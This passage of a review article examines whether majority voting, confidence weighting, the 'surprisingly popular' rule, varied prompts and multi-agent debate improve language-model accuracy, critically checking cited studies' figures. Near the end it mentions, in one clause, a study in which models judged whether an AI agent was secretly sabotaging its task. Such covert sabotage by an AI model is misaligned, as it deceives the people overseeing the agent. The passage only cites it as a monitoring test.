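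This does not necessarily mean that voting helps reasoning models less, because how the errors are spread matters only on problems where the model is usually wrong. If five of eight samples are right, the vote is right whatever the other three contain. Averaged over the ten comparisons, fewer than half the samples were right on 36.9% of the problems with reasoning off and on 13.6% with it on, so the spread of errors could decide the vote on far fewer problems with reasoning on.

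The two effects roughly cancelled out. On MATH-500, voting over eight samples raised the reasoning models' accuracy by 1.1 percentage points and the other models' accuracy by 3.5 points. But the reasoning models had fewer errors to correct, and voting removed about 25% of single-sample errors in both groups. On the other four tests, it removed about 16% of the errors for reasoning models and 9% for the others.

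Althoubi also looked at problems where only a minority of samples gave the right answer. The right answer won the vote on 9.8% of these problems for reasoning models and 14.4% for other models. A lower rate for reasoning models is expected if reasoning makes errors harder to outvote, but there were too few such problems to rule out chance.

Giving more weight to confident samples didn't improve the results. Althoubi tried seven ways of weighting the votes on eight models and five tests, which makes 280 comparisons with the plain vote. None showed a significant improvement after a correction for the number of comparisons. Before the correction, five looked significant, fewer than the roughly 14 expected by chance. Weighting changed the outcome in 1.5% of cases, and the weighted vote was right in 56.3% of those. Althoubi didn't test methods that discard unconfident samples.

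Bahuguna's measurements suggest one reason weighting votes helps so little. Even when a sample from Qwen2.5-7B disagreed with the most common answer, the model typically favored the letter it chose over the next option by odds of at least 780 million to one. The reasoning before the letter seems to have already settled the choice. Across the whole test, the model was somewhat more confident in right answers than in wrong ones. But a weighted vote has to choose among samples on the same question, and there Bahuguna found no clear difference in confidence.

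### Judging solutions and medical cases

People also use models to check someone else's work. Mazdarani and Toxtli (2026), in *Beyond the Answer Key*, gave three models worked solutions to simple equations such as 4x + 7 = 2x − 5. The models had to decide whether the final answer was right, whether every step was valid, and where the first mistake was. Half of the solutions used the usual method, and the other half used an unusual one, such as doubling both sides first. Two thirds of each half contained a deliberate error.

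On the unusual solutions, GPT-OSS 20B judged the final answer correctly 76.30% of the time with greedy decoding. A vote over seven samples at a temperature of 0.3 was right only 32.04% of the time, below the 50% expected from random guessing. The other two models had similar drops, from 71.67% to 34.35% and from 67.87% to 25.00%.

Mazdarani and Toxtli conclude that voting corrects occasional slips but reinforces a mistake that a model makes consistently. They found such a mistake in the models, which rejected 76% to 85% of the valid but unusual solutions under greedy decoding, apparently because they mistook an unfamiliar step for an error.

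But voting alone can't explain such a large drop. On a yes-or-no question, a vote does worse than a single sample only when most samples are wrong, and there can't be many such questions if the samples are usually right. If single samples at a temperature of 0.3 had also been right 76.3% of the time on average, a vote over seven of them would have been right at least 70% of the time, however the errors were spread. The vote could score 32% only if the average sample was right less than half the time. Most of the drop must therefore come from some other difference between the two set-ups, such as the change from greedy decoding to sampling. Mazdarani and Toxtli don't report the accuracy of single samples at 0.3, so their results don't show how much of the drop was due to voting.

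In the same study, after extra training on such solutions, Qwen3-14B located the first mistake correctly in 44.91% of the unusual ones with greedy decoding and in 81.67% with a vote. The training may have replaced a consistent mistake with occasional ones, which a vote can correct. However, this comparison has the same weakness, because it also changes the decoding as well as adding a vote.

Voting made almost no difference in a study of 200 multiple-choice radiology questions (Wind, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026, *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*). A radiologist had marked the wrong options that could lead to serious harm or mismanagement if a doctor acted on them. Eight models answered each question once with greedy decoding and again by voting, usually over 20 samples. The table gives the average percentages of right answers and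 of these high-risk errors.

| Information in the prompt | Right: one answer | Right: vote | High-risk errors: one answer | High-risk errors: vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 79.3 | 80.0 | 9.4 | 9.1 |
| Question and retrieved reference text | 80.8 | 81.2 | 7.4 | 6.9 |
| Question and clinicians' notes with one distracting sentence | 94.5 | 94.6 | 2.8 | 2.8 |

When the models had only the question, the samples strongly agreed on the wrong answer in about three quarters of the high-risk errors that remained after voting. Good notes from clinicians improved accuracy by about 15 percentage points, while voting never improved it by more than one point. The clinicians knew the right answers when they wrote the notes, so a real hospital couldn't expect such a large benefit. But the comparison shows that these models mostly lacked information, which drawing more samples doesn't supply.

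### Where voting helped

The clearest gains came in mathematics with open-ended answers. *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (Loo, 2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 98% with one answer to 99.6% with 15, eliminating four fifths of the errors. A second model compared the answers and chose the most consistent one, as in universal self-consistency. For Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, using 20 answers instead of one raised accuracy on HotpotQA, a test of factual questions, by only 0.4 percentage points, or one more correct answer out of 250 questions.

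Drawing more samples adds little when a model already answers almost every question correctly. In Ku (2026), *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, the five strongest models correctly answered 97% to 99% of 1,037 past questions from the American law school admission test with one sample per question. Drawing five samples per question had no meaningful effect on performance.

Voting can also help much weaker models, but it turns many of their right answers wrong. In *When Self-Consistency Hurts*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared greedy decoding with a vote over five samples for two models with a billion parameters or fewer, each in a standard and a compressed version. On mathematics problems, voting improved accuracy by 1.5 to 7 percentage points in seven of eight comparisons and lowered it by 3 points in the eighth. These net figures combine many changes in both directions. On GSM8K,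 for example, voting corrected 12% of the standard Qwen model's answers and made 10.5% wrong that had been right.

In 80% to 90% of the cases where voting replaced a right answer with a wrong one, the wrong answer won with at most two of the five votes. Unlike the confident mistakes on GPQA-Diamond, most of these errors had low agreement, so a user would have had reason not to trust the result.

Whether voting helps depends on whether a model's errors scatter. Arithmetic slips often produce different numbers, while a plausible wrong option or a misunderstood concept leads most samples to the same wrong answer. Agreement is also a better sign that an answer is right when errors scatter. For Qwen3 on MATH-500, Althoubi found that a right answer had more agreement than a wrong one in 92% to 96% of comparisons. On the other four tests combined, including the two with multiple-choice questions,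 the figure was 81% to 89%.

A question's subject isn't enough to predict the result, since even in mathematics a wrong vote can be hard to correct from the samples. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, Ma and Zhang (2026) had three reasoning models answer 150 recent competition problems, with 16 samples each. The majority vote was right 78.4% of the time. When it was wrong, the right answer appeared among the 16 samples in only 43% of cases, so even a perfect method of choosing among them would have failed in the other 57%.

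Ma and Zhang then drew eight more answers and replaced the original winner if enough of the new ones agreed on something else. Further reasoning by the same model rarely changed the result. Having the model write eight programs and running them worked better. Replacing the winner when at least six programs agreed on another answer corrected about 2.6 results per 100 and made no correct results wrong. With a threshold of five programs, it corrected 2.8 and made 0.7 wrong. Running a program can catch a calculation error, but it can't show that the model understood the problem, because a program that runs perfectly may still solve the wrong one.

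## Can confidence or surprise reveal that the majority is wrong?

On the competition problems that Ma and Zhang studied, the right answer appeared among the 16 samples 87.7% of the time, 9.3 percentage points more often than it won the vote. A rule that could recognise the right answers that lost the vote could therefore have raised accuracy by up to that much without a verifier. The vote count can't identify those answers, so researchers have looked for other signs, such as the model's confidence in each sample, the reasoning in the sample, or whether an answer is more popular than expected.

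### Giving confident samples more weight

A confidence-weighted vote gives each sample a score and adds up the scores for each answer. In *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025) compared several ways to get the score. The simplest is to ask the model how confident it is, either on a scale from 0 to 100 or as a 0 or 1. Another is to use the probability the model gave its own text, adjusted for length. In a method called P(True), the model marks its own answer as 1 (right) or 0 (wrong), and the score is the probability of the token "1".

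If sample $i$ ends in answer $a_i$ and has score $c_i$, the weighted vote returns

$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{c_i/\tau}\,\mathbf{1}(a_i = a).$$

The constant $\tau$ sets how much confidence matters. A very large $\tau$ gives the plain majority vote, and a very small one gives the single most confident sample.

Weighting votes well could greatly reduce the number of samples needed. If a question has two possible answers and each sample is right 60% of the time, a plain vote needs about 40 samples to be right 90% of the time. If each right sample counted as two votes, nine samples would be enough.

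Real confidence scores are much less informative. Taubenfeld and colleagues tested nine open models on about 17,000 questions in mathematics, logic and general knowledge. The table gives their average results for a weighted vote over ten samples. The last column shows how often a right sample had a higher confidence score than a wrong sample for the same question.

| Source of the score | Relative gain in accuracy | Plain votes needed to match it | Right sample scored higher |
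|---|---|---|---|
| Stated, 0 or 1 | 0.2% | 11.1 | 52.2% |
| Stated, 0 to 100 | 0.4% | 14.4 | 56.1% |
| Probability of the text | 0.8% | 14.6 | 59.0% |
| P(True) | 1.1% | 18.6 | 62.3% |

If a plain vote scored 70%, using P(True) would raise accuracy to about 70.8%. The saving in samples looks much more impressive than the gain in accuracy because a plain vote improves so slowly after the first ten samples that it would need many more to match even a small gain.

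The 0-or-1 rating was the least useful for voting even though it was the best calibrated, meaning its scores came closest to the actual rates of right answers. For example, a model that is right 95% of the time on easy questions and 5% of the time on hard ones, and reports those figures as its confidence, is perfectly calibrated. But all its samples on a given question have the same score, so weighting the votes by confidence never changes the winner.

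A weighted vote can overturn a wrong majority only if the correct samples have much more weight on average than the wrong ones. As samples are added, the vote converges to the answer with the highest product of vote share and average weight. If 30% of the samples are correct and the other 70% share one wrong answer, the correct ones must weigh more than 2.3 times as much on average. A small $\tau$ can turn slight differences in confidence into a weight ratio that large, but then a few samples determine the result.

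Choosing $\tau$ also requires an answer key. Taubenfeld and colleagues tuned it on a tenth of their questions. Ten weighted samples matched 18.6 plain ones with the tuned $\tau$ and 14.8 when the raw P(True) scores were the weights, so most of the benefit in their tests did not depend on tuning.

*When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) also reports gains from stated confidence, in a small study of OpenAI's gpt-4.1-nano with 16 samples on each prompt from eight classification tasks. Scores from 0 to 10 worked better than three verbal levels, and both beat the plain vote. But the prompts for the plain vote didn't ask about confidence, so asking about it may have changed some answers. Taubenfeld and colleagues avoided this problem by asking for a rating only after the answer was complete. The gpt-4.1-nano paper recommends testing such weights on the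 intended task before relying on them, which again requires an answer key. That advice is worth taking seriously because none of Althoubi's 280 comparisons showed a significant gain from weighting.

### Ranking samples by self-certainty

A model's probabilities contain more information than the probability of the tokens it happened to pick. At each step, they may be concentrated on one token or spread over many. Kang, Zhao and Song built a confidence score from this in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty* (2025). For an answer of $n$ tokens and a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, self-certainty is

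$$-\frac{1}{nV}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{V}\log\big(V\,p_{ij}\big),$$

where $p_{ij}$ is the probability of token $j$ at step $i$. It measures how far the probabilities are from being equal. With a vocabulary of only two tokens, a step with probabilities of 50% and 50% would score 0, one with 90% and 10% would score 0.51, and one with 99% and 1% would score 1.61.

Kang and colleagues tested self-certainty on mathematics problems published after the release of the model they used, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Choosing the most self-certain answer gave better results as the number of samples rose to 64, while other confidence measures stopped improving at about 16. Most of the other measures favoured long answers, but self-certainty hardly varied with length.

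Even so, choosing the most self-certain answer was less accurate than a plain vote on mathematics problems with definite answers, because some wrong samples had very high scores. Kang and colleagues therefore used self-certainty to weight the vote. They ranked the $N$ samples by self-certainty and gave the sample in place $r$ a weight of $(N-r+1)^p$, where the exponent $p$ sets how much the ranking matters. They report that this consistently beat the plain vote across their reasoning tests.

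Kang and colleagues give the example of a word problem about 16 glasses that cost $5 each, with every second glass at 60% of that price. A pair costs $8, so eight pairs cost $64. Six samples, from most to least self-certain, gave 12.5, 64, 64, 50, 50 and 50. The table shows the total weight of each answer. Kang and colleagues calculate the weights for an exponent of 1, and the other rows follow from their formula.

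| Exponent $p$ | Weight of 50 | Weight of 64 | Weight of 12.5 | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain vote) | 3 | 2 | 1 | 50 |
| 1 | 6 | 9 | 6 | 64 |
| 2 | 14 | 41 | 36 | 64 |
| 3 | 36 | 189 | 216 | 12.5 |

Each of the three answers wins for some exponent. The six samples don't show which exponent to use, so someone without an answer key has to take one from other questions and hope it suits this question.

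### Looking at groups and at the reasoning

A minority may also be more likely to be right if its samples agree closely and reason alike. In *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?*, Sakai, Song and Larson (2026) drew 128 samples per question from the small model Qwen3-1.7B and split them into 16 groups of eight. Each group gives part of its vote to its own most common answer, and the more its samples agree, the larger that part is. It passes the rest to groups with similar written reasoning, which pass on part of what they receive, until every vote has gone to an answer. On one philosophy question, this procedure chose the right answer even though only six groups backed it and ten backed a wrong one.

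On 12,032 questions from MMLU-Pro, the method raised accuracy from 40.7% to 42.2%. Of the 8,099 questions without a dominant answer, the method was right and the plain vote wrong on 366, while the reverse was true on 185. So the samples contained some usable information beyond the groups' votes.

The comparison gives the new method an advantage, though. The plain vote gave each of the 16 groups one vote instead of counting all 128 samples, so a group that split five to three counted as much as a unanimous one. Sakai and colleagues also counted every tie as a wrong answer, and a weighted vote hardly ever ties. Part of the gain may come from breaking ties and using the vote counts within each group, which a plain vote over all 128 samples would also do.

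They also tried P(True), the best-performing confidence score in the study by Taubenfeld and colleagues. Given one right and one wrong answer, P(True) was higher for the right one only about 47% of the time, slightly worse than a coin toss. Whether higher confidence means an answer is more likely to be right evidently varies from model to model, and the scores alone don't show whether it does for a given model.

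Some systems have a model read the competing arguments. *PoTRE* (2026) describes one that combines the answers of four AI agents. When a right answer lost the vote, the combining step recovered it in 22% to 41% of cases. The method in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) recovered 65% of outvoted right answers on GSM8K's grade-school problems and 82% on AMC competition problems.

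A user can't apply such a method only where the majority is wrong, so the errors it adds elsewhere matter too. When the majority was right, auditing kept the right answer 97.3% of the time on GSM8K and 91.7% on AMC. At those rates, auditing improves accuracy on GSM8K only if the right answer is outvoted more than once for every 24 questions the majority gets right, and on AMC only if it is outvoted more than once for every ten. On Ma and Zhang's problems, the right answer was outvoted about once for every eight. With the AMC rates, auditing would correct about 7.6 results per 100 on those problems and spoil about 6.5.

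### Choosing the answer that is more popular than expected

Confidence is little help in finding the right answer when the people who are wrong feel as sure as those who are right. In a 2017 *Nature* article, Drazen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy proposed instead asking everyone to answer a question and predict how others will answer. Their rule chooses the answer that gets more votes than people predicted, which they call the surprisingly popular answer.

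The standard example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. It isn't (the capital is Harrisburg), but Philadelphia is much better known. Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, work through it with invented numbers. Suppose 80% of people wrongly say yes and expect 95% of people to agree with them. The other 20% know the answer is no, but they also know how common the mistake is and predict that 80% will say yes. The average prediction is

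$$0.8 \times 95\% + 0.2 \times 80\% = 92\%.$$

Only 80% say yes, which is less than predicted. "No" gets 20% of the votes when people expected 8%, so "no" wins.

The result depends on the minority's prediction. If the people who know about Harrisburg assumed that nearly everyone else knew too, and predicted that only 10% would say yes, the average prediction would fall to 78%. "Yes" would then be the surprisingly popular answer, and the rule would return the majority's wrong answer.

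Denisov-Blanch and colleagues list three conditions under which Prelec, Seung and McCoy proved that the rule finds the correct answer. People must report their beliefs honestly, their predictions about others must be unbiased, and some of them must have access to the correct answer. The proof also assumes that people start with the same beliefs and revise them rationally using their own information.

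The rule can select the wrong answer when a misinformed minority predicts the vote better than the majority does. Suppose 10% of people believe that the moon landings were faked and know that 90% disagree, while the other 90% expect 97% to agree with them. The average prediction for "real" is 96.3%, more than the 90% who say it, so the rule selects "faked". Someone who doesn't already know the answer can't distinguish this case from the Philadelphia one from the votes and predictions alone.

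### Could one model's samples contain an informed minority?

Language models seem prone to the Philadelphia mistake. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) measured the popularity of multiple-choice options by their Wikipedia page views, and reported that the errors of 22 models leaned towards the popular options. But the surprise rule also needs a minority that knows the right answer and expects the majority to get it wrong.

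In a human crowd, the minority knows something the others don't. All the samples from one model come from the same weights and the same prompt, so none of them has access to information the others lack. They can still mention different facts. A sample that reasons before answering might mention Harrisburg and note that people often confuse the two cities, while another might never mention Harrisburg. If each sample also predicted the vote after giving its answer, the samples that had mentioned Harrisburg might predict differently from the rest, as the rule requires.

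An early attempt looked for the crowd in the training text instead. Goel (2023), in *On the Truthfulness of 'Surprisingly Likely' Responses of Large Language Models*, treated each passage that a model had learned from as one report of an answer. The score of a response $r$ to a question $q$ was

$$\frac{P(r \mid q)}{P(r \mid \text{"?"})},$$

the probability of the response after the question divided by its probability after a bare question mark. Goel's illustration is a question about which Dutch city is the seat of government. Amsterdam is a likely answer to almost any question about a Dutch city, but The Hague is not. If the question raised the probability of Amsterdam from 40% to 50% and that of The Hague from 5% to 30%, the scores would be 1.25 and 6, and The Hague would win despite being less probable.

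Goel tested this on seven versions of GPT-2 and LLaMA-2, which chose from lists of true and false answers. On TruthfulQA, accuracy rose by up to 24 percentage points over standard ways of choosing, and by up to 70 points in some categories, though it didn't rise in a few. TruthfulQA suits the method unusually well because its questions target popular misconceptions, where marking down popular answers should help most. The models are also old and weren't trained to follow instructions. Goel's method needs neither samples nor predictions about a vote, so its success doesn't show that a minority of samples is more reliable than the majority.

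A theoretical result points against the surprise rule for language models. In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025) estimated the predictions the rule needs from how different models' answers correlate across many questions, instead of asking the models for them. Under their assumptions, the right answer's expected lead is never larger with the surprise rule than with a plain vote. They suggest that language models share fewer systematic misconceptions than human crowds, so the rule has fewer errors to correct.

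Ai and colleagues also prove that if all voters are equally accurate, no method that uses only their answers can beat a plain vote, and they apply this result to repeated samples from one model. The proof assumes that votes are independent once the right answer is known, which isn't true of a model's samples across a set of questions. The theorem doesn't cover methods that also use confidence scores, so those could still help.

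Neither confidence nor surprise can overturn a unanimous vote. If all 25 sampled answers are "yes", confidence weighting gives "yes" all the weight whatever the confidence scores are, and its 100% share of the vote can't be lower than its predicted share.

### Five rules tested on 335 questions

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues ran the broadest test of these ideas on questions whose answers they hid from the models and the voting rules. They used five open-weight models, from Gemma-3-4B to Qwen3-235B, and drew 25 samples per question at temperature 0.7 and another 25 at 1.0. They also asked the models to rate their confidence from 0 to 100 and to predict how many language models would say yes.

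All the questions had two possible answers. One hundred came from BoolQ, a set of factual questions, and 100 from Com2Sense, which asks whether an everyday scenario makes sense. Another 100 asked about events after the models' training data ended, and the researchers already knew the outcomes. The last 35 came from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions written by experts.

The five voting rules were a plain vote, the single most confident answer, a vote weighted by confidence, a vote weighted by predicted popularity, and the surprise rule. The table shows the percentage of right answers, averaged over the published results for the individual models at a temperature of 1.0. Gemma has no results for Com2Sense.

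| Questions | One sample | Plain vote | Most confident | Weighted by confidence | Weighted by prediction | Surprise rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 72 | 74 | 72 | 74 | 72 | 74 |
| Com2Sense | 64 | 46 | 48 | 46 | 44 | 50 |
| Future events | 51 | 50 | 52 | 51 | 49 | 50 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 20 | 19 | 16 | 16 | 19 | 19 |

No rule consistently beat a single sample, even when the researchers pooled the votes of all five models. On BoolQ, though, GPT-OSS-20B rose from 74.0% with one sample to 79.9% with a plain vote, and GPT-OSS-120B rose from 80.1% to 84.0% when its votes were weighted by confidence. Weighting by predicted popularity raised Gemma from 61.1% to 69.9% but lowered GPT-OSS-20B to 66.9%. Without an answer key, nobody could have known in advance which rule would suit which model.

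With only 100 questions, the study was too small to detect modest gains, such as the one-point improvement Taubenfeld and colleagues found with 17,000 questions. The 95% confidence interval for a vote's accuracy extends about eight to ten points on either side. For GPT-OSS-20B's 79.9%, it runs from 72% to 88%. The two studies are therefore compatible. Together they suggest that confidence gives a small benefit on some reasoning questions, but neither shows a large, dependable one.

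On future events, all the voting rules scored between 41% and 55% for every model, and none of the results was clearly different from chance. This fits the idea that voting can't supply missing information. It is weaker evidence about forecasting in general, because the models had no news to consult and could answer only yes or no. Averaging probabilities can improve a forecast even when the majority answer stays the same.

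The large drop on Com2Sense is hard to believe. For GPT-OSS-20B, single samples were right 62.5% of the time and the plain vote 38.9%. Both figures can hold only if at least 38% of the samples were right, on average, on the questions where the vote was wrong. Votes that close would often change with a fresh set of samples, yet the most common answer changed between the two temperatures in only 1.5% of cases on this question set. Something other than voting, such as the handling of unreadable replies, may explain much of the drop.

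The results on Humanity's Last Exam also call for caution. There were 35 questions, so each one is worth almost three percentage points. The exam's makers had removed questions that leading models of the time could answer, which helps explain how models could score far below the 50% expected from guessing.

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues give conflicting accounts of how the surprise rule performs on this set. In the main text, they report that reversing the rule's answers would be right 80% of the time, which implies that the rule is right about 20% of the time. In an appendix, they say the rule brings large gains on this set, but their figures for individual models show none. They also treat the 80% as evidence that surprise tends to favor the wrong answer here. But on yes-or-no questions, reversing any method that is right 20% of the time gives 80%. Reversing single samples or the plain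 vote would have worked just as well, so the 80% isn't evidence about surprise in particular.

The test of the surprise rule was also less direct than the human version. The models made their predictions in a separate prompt that didn't show them their own answers, so a sample that had recalled the equivalent of Harrisburg couldn't use it when predicting. The prompt also asked about language models in general, while the votes in the table came from one model at a time. A fairer test would have each sample answer first and then predict what other samples from the same model will say.

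The version of the study for the 2026 ICML conference is retitled *Truthfulness Does Not Scale Like Reasoning*. Its summary still concludes, though more cautiously, that asking more models, or one model more often, usually doesn't make answers more truthful.

### Agreement where there is nothing to know

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues attribute the failure of all five rules to correlated errors. Part of their evidence is that raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.0 changed the most common answer in only 2.9% of the 1,575 combinations of model and question. They conclude that extra randomness changes the wording more than the answer.

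This largely follows from the definition of temperature. Raising the temperature doesn't change how tokens rank by likelihood. The prompts asked for just "yes" or "no", so for a model that replies at once, the more likely reply should be the same at both temperatures. The rate was only 0.4% for Gemma, which doesn't reason first, and 6.6% for GPT-OSS-20B, which does. The low overall rate confirms that voting returns the model's most likely answer, but it would be just as low if that answer were always right.

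The random-string control is more revealing. The researchers showed different models 10,000 strings of 32 random characters and told each model to choose A, B, C or D for each one. No choice was correct, yet some pairs of models agreed clearly more often than chance. The highest values of Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, were around 0.35. Kappa takes into account how often each model picks each letter, so a shared preference for one letter can't explain this result. The models must have been reacting to the strings in similar ways, perhaps by picking a letter that appeared in them.

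*The One-Word Census* (2026) gave 105 models from more than twenty laboratories more natural requests with no right answer and found even stronger agreement. The models answered "oak" 95% of the time when asked for a tree, and "serendipity" 46% of the time when asked simply to pick a word. Even the exceptions were alike, since mustard made up 91% of the condiment answers other than ketchup.

These experiments compare different models, so they matter most for attempts to pool answers across models. They are also a reminder that a single model's answers can agree because of a habit of answering rather than knowledge. For example, a model might answer "oak" 95 times in 100 even when the correct answer is another tree.

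Results in mathematics were more mixed. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues drew 200 samples per problem on 128 problems from the MATH benchmark. When the most common answer was wrong, it accounted for 65% to 87% of all the wrong samples, depending on the model. On the harder AIME problems, the figure was 20% to 63%. They argue that voting helps in mathematics because verifiers can filter out the errors, but the plain vote of Wang and colleagues helped without a verifier. A better explanation is that wrong samples are spread over many different answers, so the correct answer can still get the most votes.

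Denisov-Blanch and colleagues also found that the models' predictions of how many models would say yes correlated strongly with the actual votes, while their confidence correlated only weakly with being right. Predicting the vote may be easier than judging truth because a model can simply report the answer it produces most readily, and other models trained on similar text will tend to give the same one. Weighting votes by such predictions mostly gives extra weight to answers that were already popular.

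They propose instead using predicted agreement as a warning that a system should look something up or ask a person. But strong agreement alone would be a poor warning, because Ding's data showed that it tends to mark the safer answers. Low agreement is a better reason to check an answer, though relying on it misses consistent mistakes.

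## Can the samples be made into a more diverse crowd?

More samples of the same kind can't help when a model's most common answer is wrong, so researchers have tried to make the samples less alike. They raise the temperature, use different instructions for each sample, have copies of the model respond to one another's answers, or add samples from other models.

More varied samples help the vote only if they are more accurate on questions the usual samples get wrong, which is harder to achieve than variety. Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly 40% of the time, and someone rewords the prompt for half of the samples. The right answer's share of the vote then approaches the average of the model's accuracy under the two prompts. If the model is right 50% of the time with the new prompt, the average is 45% and the wrong answer still wins. If it is right 70% of the time, the average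 is 55% and the right answer wins. The same mixture can also make the vote wrong on questions where only the usual prompt tends to produce the right answer.

### Raising the temperature

A higher temperature adds no information and rarely changes which answer is the most common. Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, compared votes over samples drawn at a single temperature with votes over samples drawn at a range of temperatures between 0.5 and 1.0. They tested 23 open models, most of them small, on arithmetic, word problems and two sets of multiple-choice questions. Average accuracy was 0.1 to 0.4 percentage points lower with the mixed temperatures, a difference well within chance.

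### Giving each sample its own instructions

Different instructions could do more. Psychologists tried something similar with students, telling them to doubt their first guess in the hope that the second would be more useful. Nitarach (2026), in *Model Capability Dominates*, tried varying the instructions in AIMO 3, a competition that gives an AI system five hours on one graphics processor to solve 50 olympiad-level problems. The system made up to eight attempts at each problem with OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b at temperature 1.0. Each attempt could run Python code, and confident attempts counted for more in the vote.

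Nitarach wrote three alternatives to the original prompt. One was an instruction to try small cases and look for a pattern, another to work backwards from the constraints, and the third to classify the problem and apply a standard technique.

| Instructions for the eight attempts | Problems solved out of 50 |
|---|---|
| Original prompt for all eight | 39.3 (mean of 21 runs) |
| Original for five, alternatives for three | 40 |
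| Original for three, alternatives for five | 40 |
| Two attempts with each of the four prompts | 38 |
| Small cases for all eight | 37 |
| Working backwards for all eight | 39 |
| Classifying for all eight | 36 |

The scores are too noisy to support Nitarach's conclusion that more diversity made the results worse. The 21 runs with the original prompt ranged from 34 to 42 problems solved, with a standard deviation of 1.7, so 38 and 40 are both ordinary results for that prompt. Another strategy, writing code first, solved 41 problems on its first run but only 38 and 34 when Nitarach repeated it. The experiment makes a large gain from mixing these prompts unlikely, but it gives little evidence about a small gain or loss.

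The paper's explanation is that a high temperature had already removed any correlation between the attempts' errors, leaving nothing for different prompts to remove. As evidence, Nitarach estimated the correlation on individual problems and got a negative number all 19 times. But the formula can't give anything else. If $v$ of $N$ attempts at a problem are right and $p = v/N$, the estimate is

$$\hat{\rho} = \frac{\dfrac{v(v-1)}{N(N-1)} - p^2}{p(1-p)} = -\frac{1}{N-1}.$$

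With eight attempts, the estimate is −0.143 whether one of them is right or seven are, because the number of right attempts cancels out. The estimate therefore gives no information about how often the model's attempts fail together.

The claim in the title has better support. With the same procedure and number of attempts, the smaller gpt-oss-20b solved 31 problems on average over three runs, about eight fewer than the larger model. At temperature 1.0, no mixture of prompts moved the larger model's score by more than 1.3 problems from its average. The competition's hosts also found that 20 attempts by the larger model would include a right answer to about 45.5 problems. A verifier might therefore have raised the score by several problems, which no choice of prompt did.

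Instructions can also assign each sample a persona. Ferreira and colleagues wrote 50 unconventional personas, including a Zen master who speaks in koans. They used each model's internal representations of the personas to choose sets of three that ranged from nearly identical to as different as possible. Three copies of the model each took on one persona, answered, read one another's answers and then voted.

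Three nearly identical personas lowered accuracy by 4.3 percentage points on GSM8K and by 7.3 on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday multiple-choice questions, compared with the same procedure without personas. Very different personas lowered it somewhat less. In the first round, before any discussion, copies with very different personas disagreed no more often than copies with similar ones.

Roles that suit the subject may work better. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) gave copies of Qwen2.5-7B roles such as doctor and psychologist for a set of medical questions. A vote over their answers was right 82.4% of the time, compared with 79.4% without the roles, a difference small enough to be chance. On GSM8K, where the roles included a lawyer and an economist, the accuracy of a single answer fell from 87.1% to 80.5%. The accuracy of the vote hardly changed (93.7% with roles, 94.0% without),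 so voting corrected nearly all the extra mistakes the roles caused.

### Letting copies of a model discuss

The usual way to have copies of a model discuss a question is multi-agent debate. Several copies answer separately, read one another's answers and answer again, for one or more rounds, before a final vote. Debates often beat a single answer. But a debate also begins with several samples, so to show that the discussion helps, it needs to beat a plain vote over independent samples.

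Choi and colleagues compared debate with voting, using five copies of a model and seven sets of questions. For Qwen2.5-7B, a single answer was right 72.1% of the time on average, the best form of debate 73.8%, and a vote over five first answers 76.9%. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 62.0%, 69.9% and 72.4%. Much of the gap between voting and debate for Qwen came from simple arithmetic, where the vote scored 99% and no form of debate scored above 84%. On the other sets, the two methods were often close.

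They explain the result by modelling each copy's belief as an urn of coloured balls. Suppose a copy's urn holds six balls for the right answer and four for a wrong one, so it answers correctly 60% of the time. It then reads five answers, each with a 60% chance of being right, and adds a matching ball for each. On average it adds three balls for the right answer and two for the wrong one, and (6 + 3)/(10 + 5) is still 60%. A particular debate can move the copy's belief either way, but the expected belief never changes, which makes the process a martingale.

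The proof assumes that copies count one another's answers without judging the arguments. A copy that recognised a flaw in another's reasoning could give that answer less weight, and discussion would make it more likely to answer correctly. In the experiments, the copies' average accuracy stayed roughly flat across rounds, so these models seem to have gained little from reading the arguments.

Choi and colleagues greatly improved the debates by freezing a copy's answer as soon as it was right, but that requires an answer key. Without one, they tried freezing any answer that matched the majority. This raised the average for Qwen's debates to about 76%, still slightly below the plain vote.

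Ferreira and colleagues found that discussion led participants to change a wrong answer to a right one in 7.6% of cases and a right answer to a wrong one in 4.0%. But three copies debating for three rounds produce nine answers, and a vote over nine independent samples did just as well. Average accuracy was 80.4% for a single answer, 84.4% for a debate and 84.8% for the vote. The debate processed 3.4 times as many tokens as the vote, because every copy reads the others' answers again in each round.

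An early version of this comparison made debate look almost two percentage points worse than voting. The transcripts were too long for the memory set aside for some models, so those models returned empty answers, which were counted as wrong. The gap disappeared when the models had enough memory.

### When the participants are different models

Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026), in *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, got better results from discussion between different models, using a procedure adapted from experiments with people. Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5-nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite each gave an answer with a short justification. They then chatted for up to ten rounds, in messages of about seven words, and tried to agree on one answer. In three of the four studies, each model also gave a new answer of its own afterwards.

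In the first study, the models estimated how many plastic discs were in a jar, using 14 photographs. In the others, the models rated 100 conference papers that human reviewers had either rejected or chosen for a talk, judged whether an AI agent was secretly sabotaging its task, and forecast results at the 2026 football World Cup.

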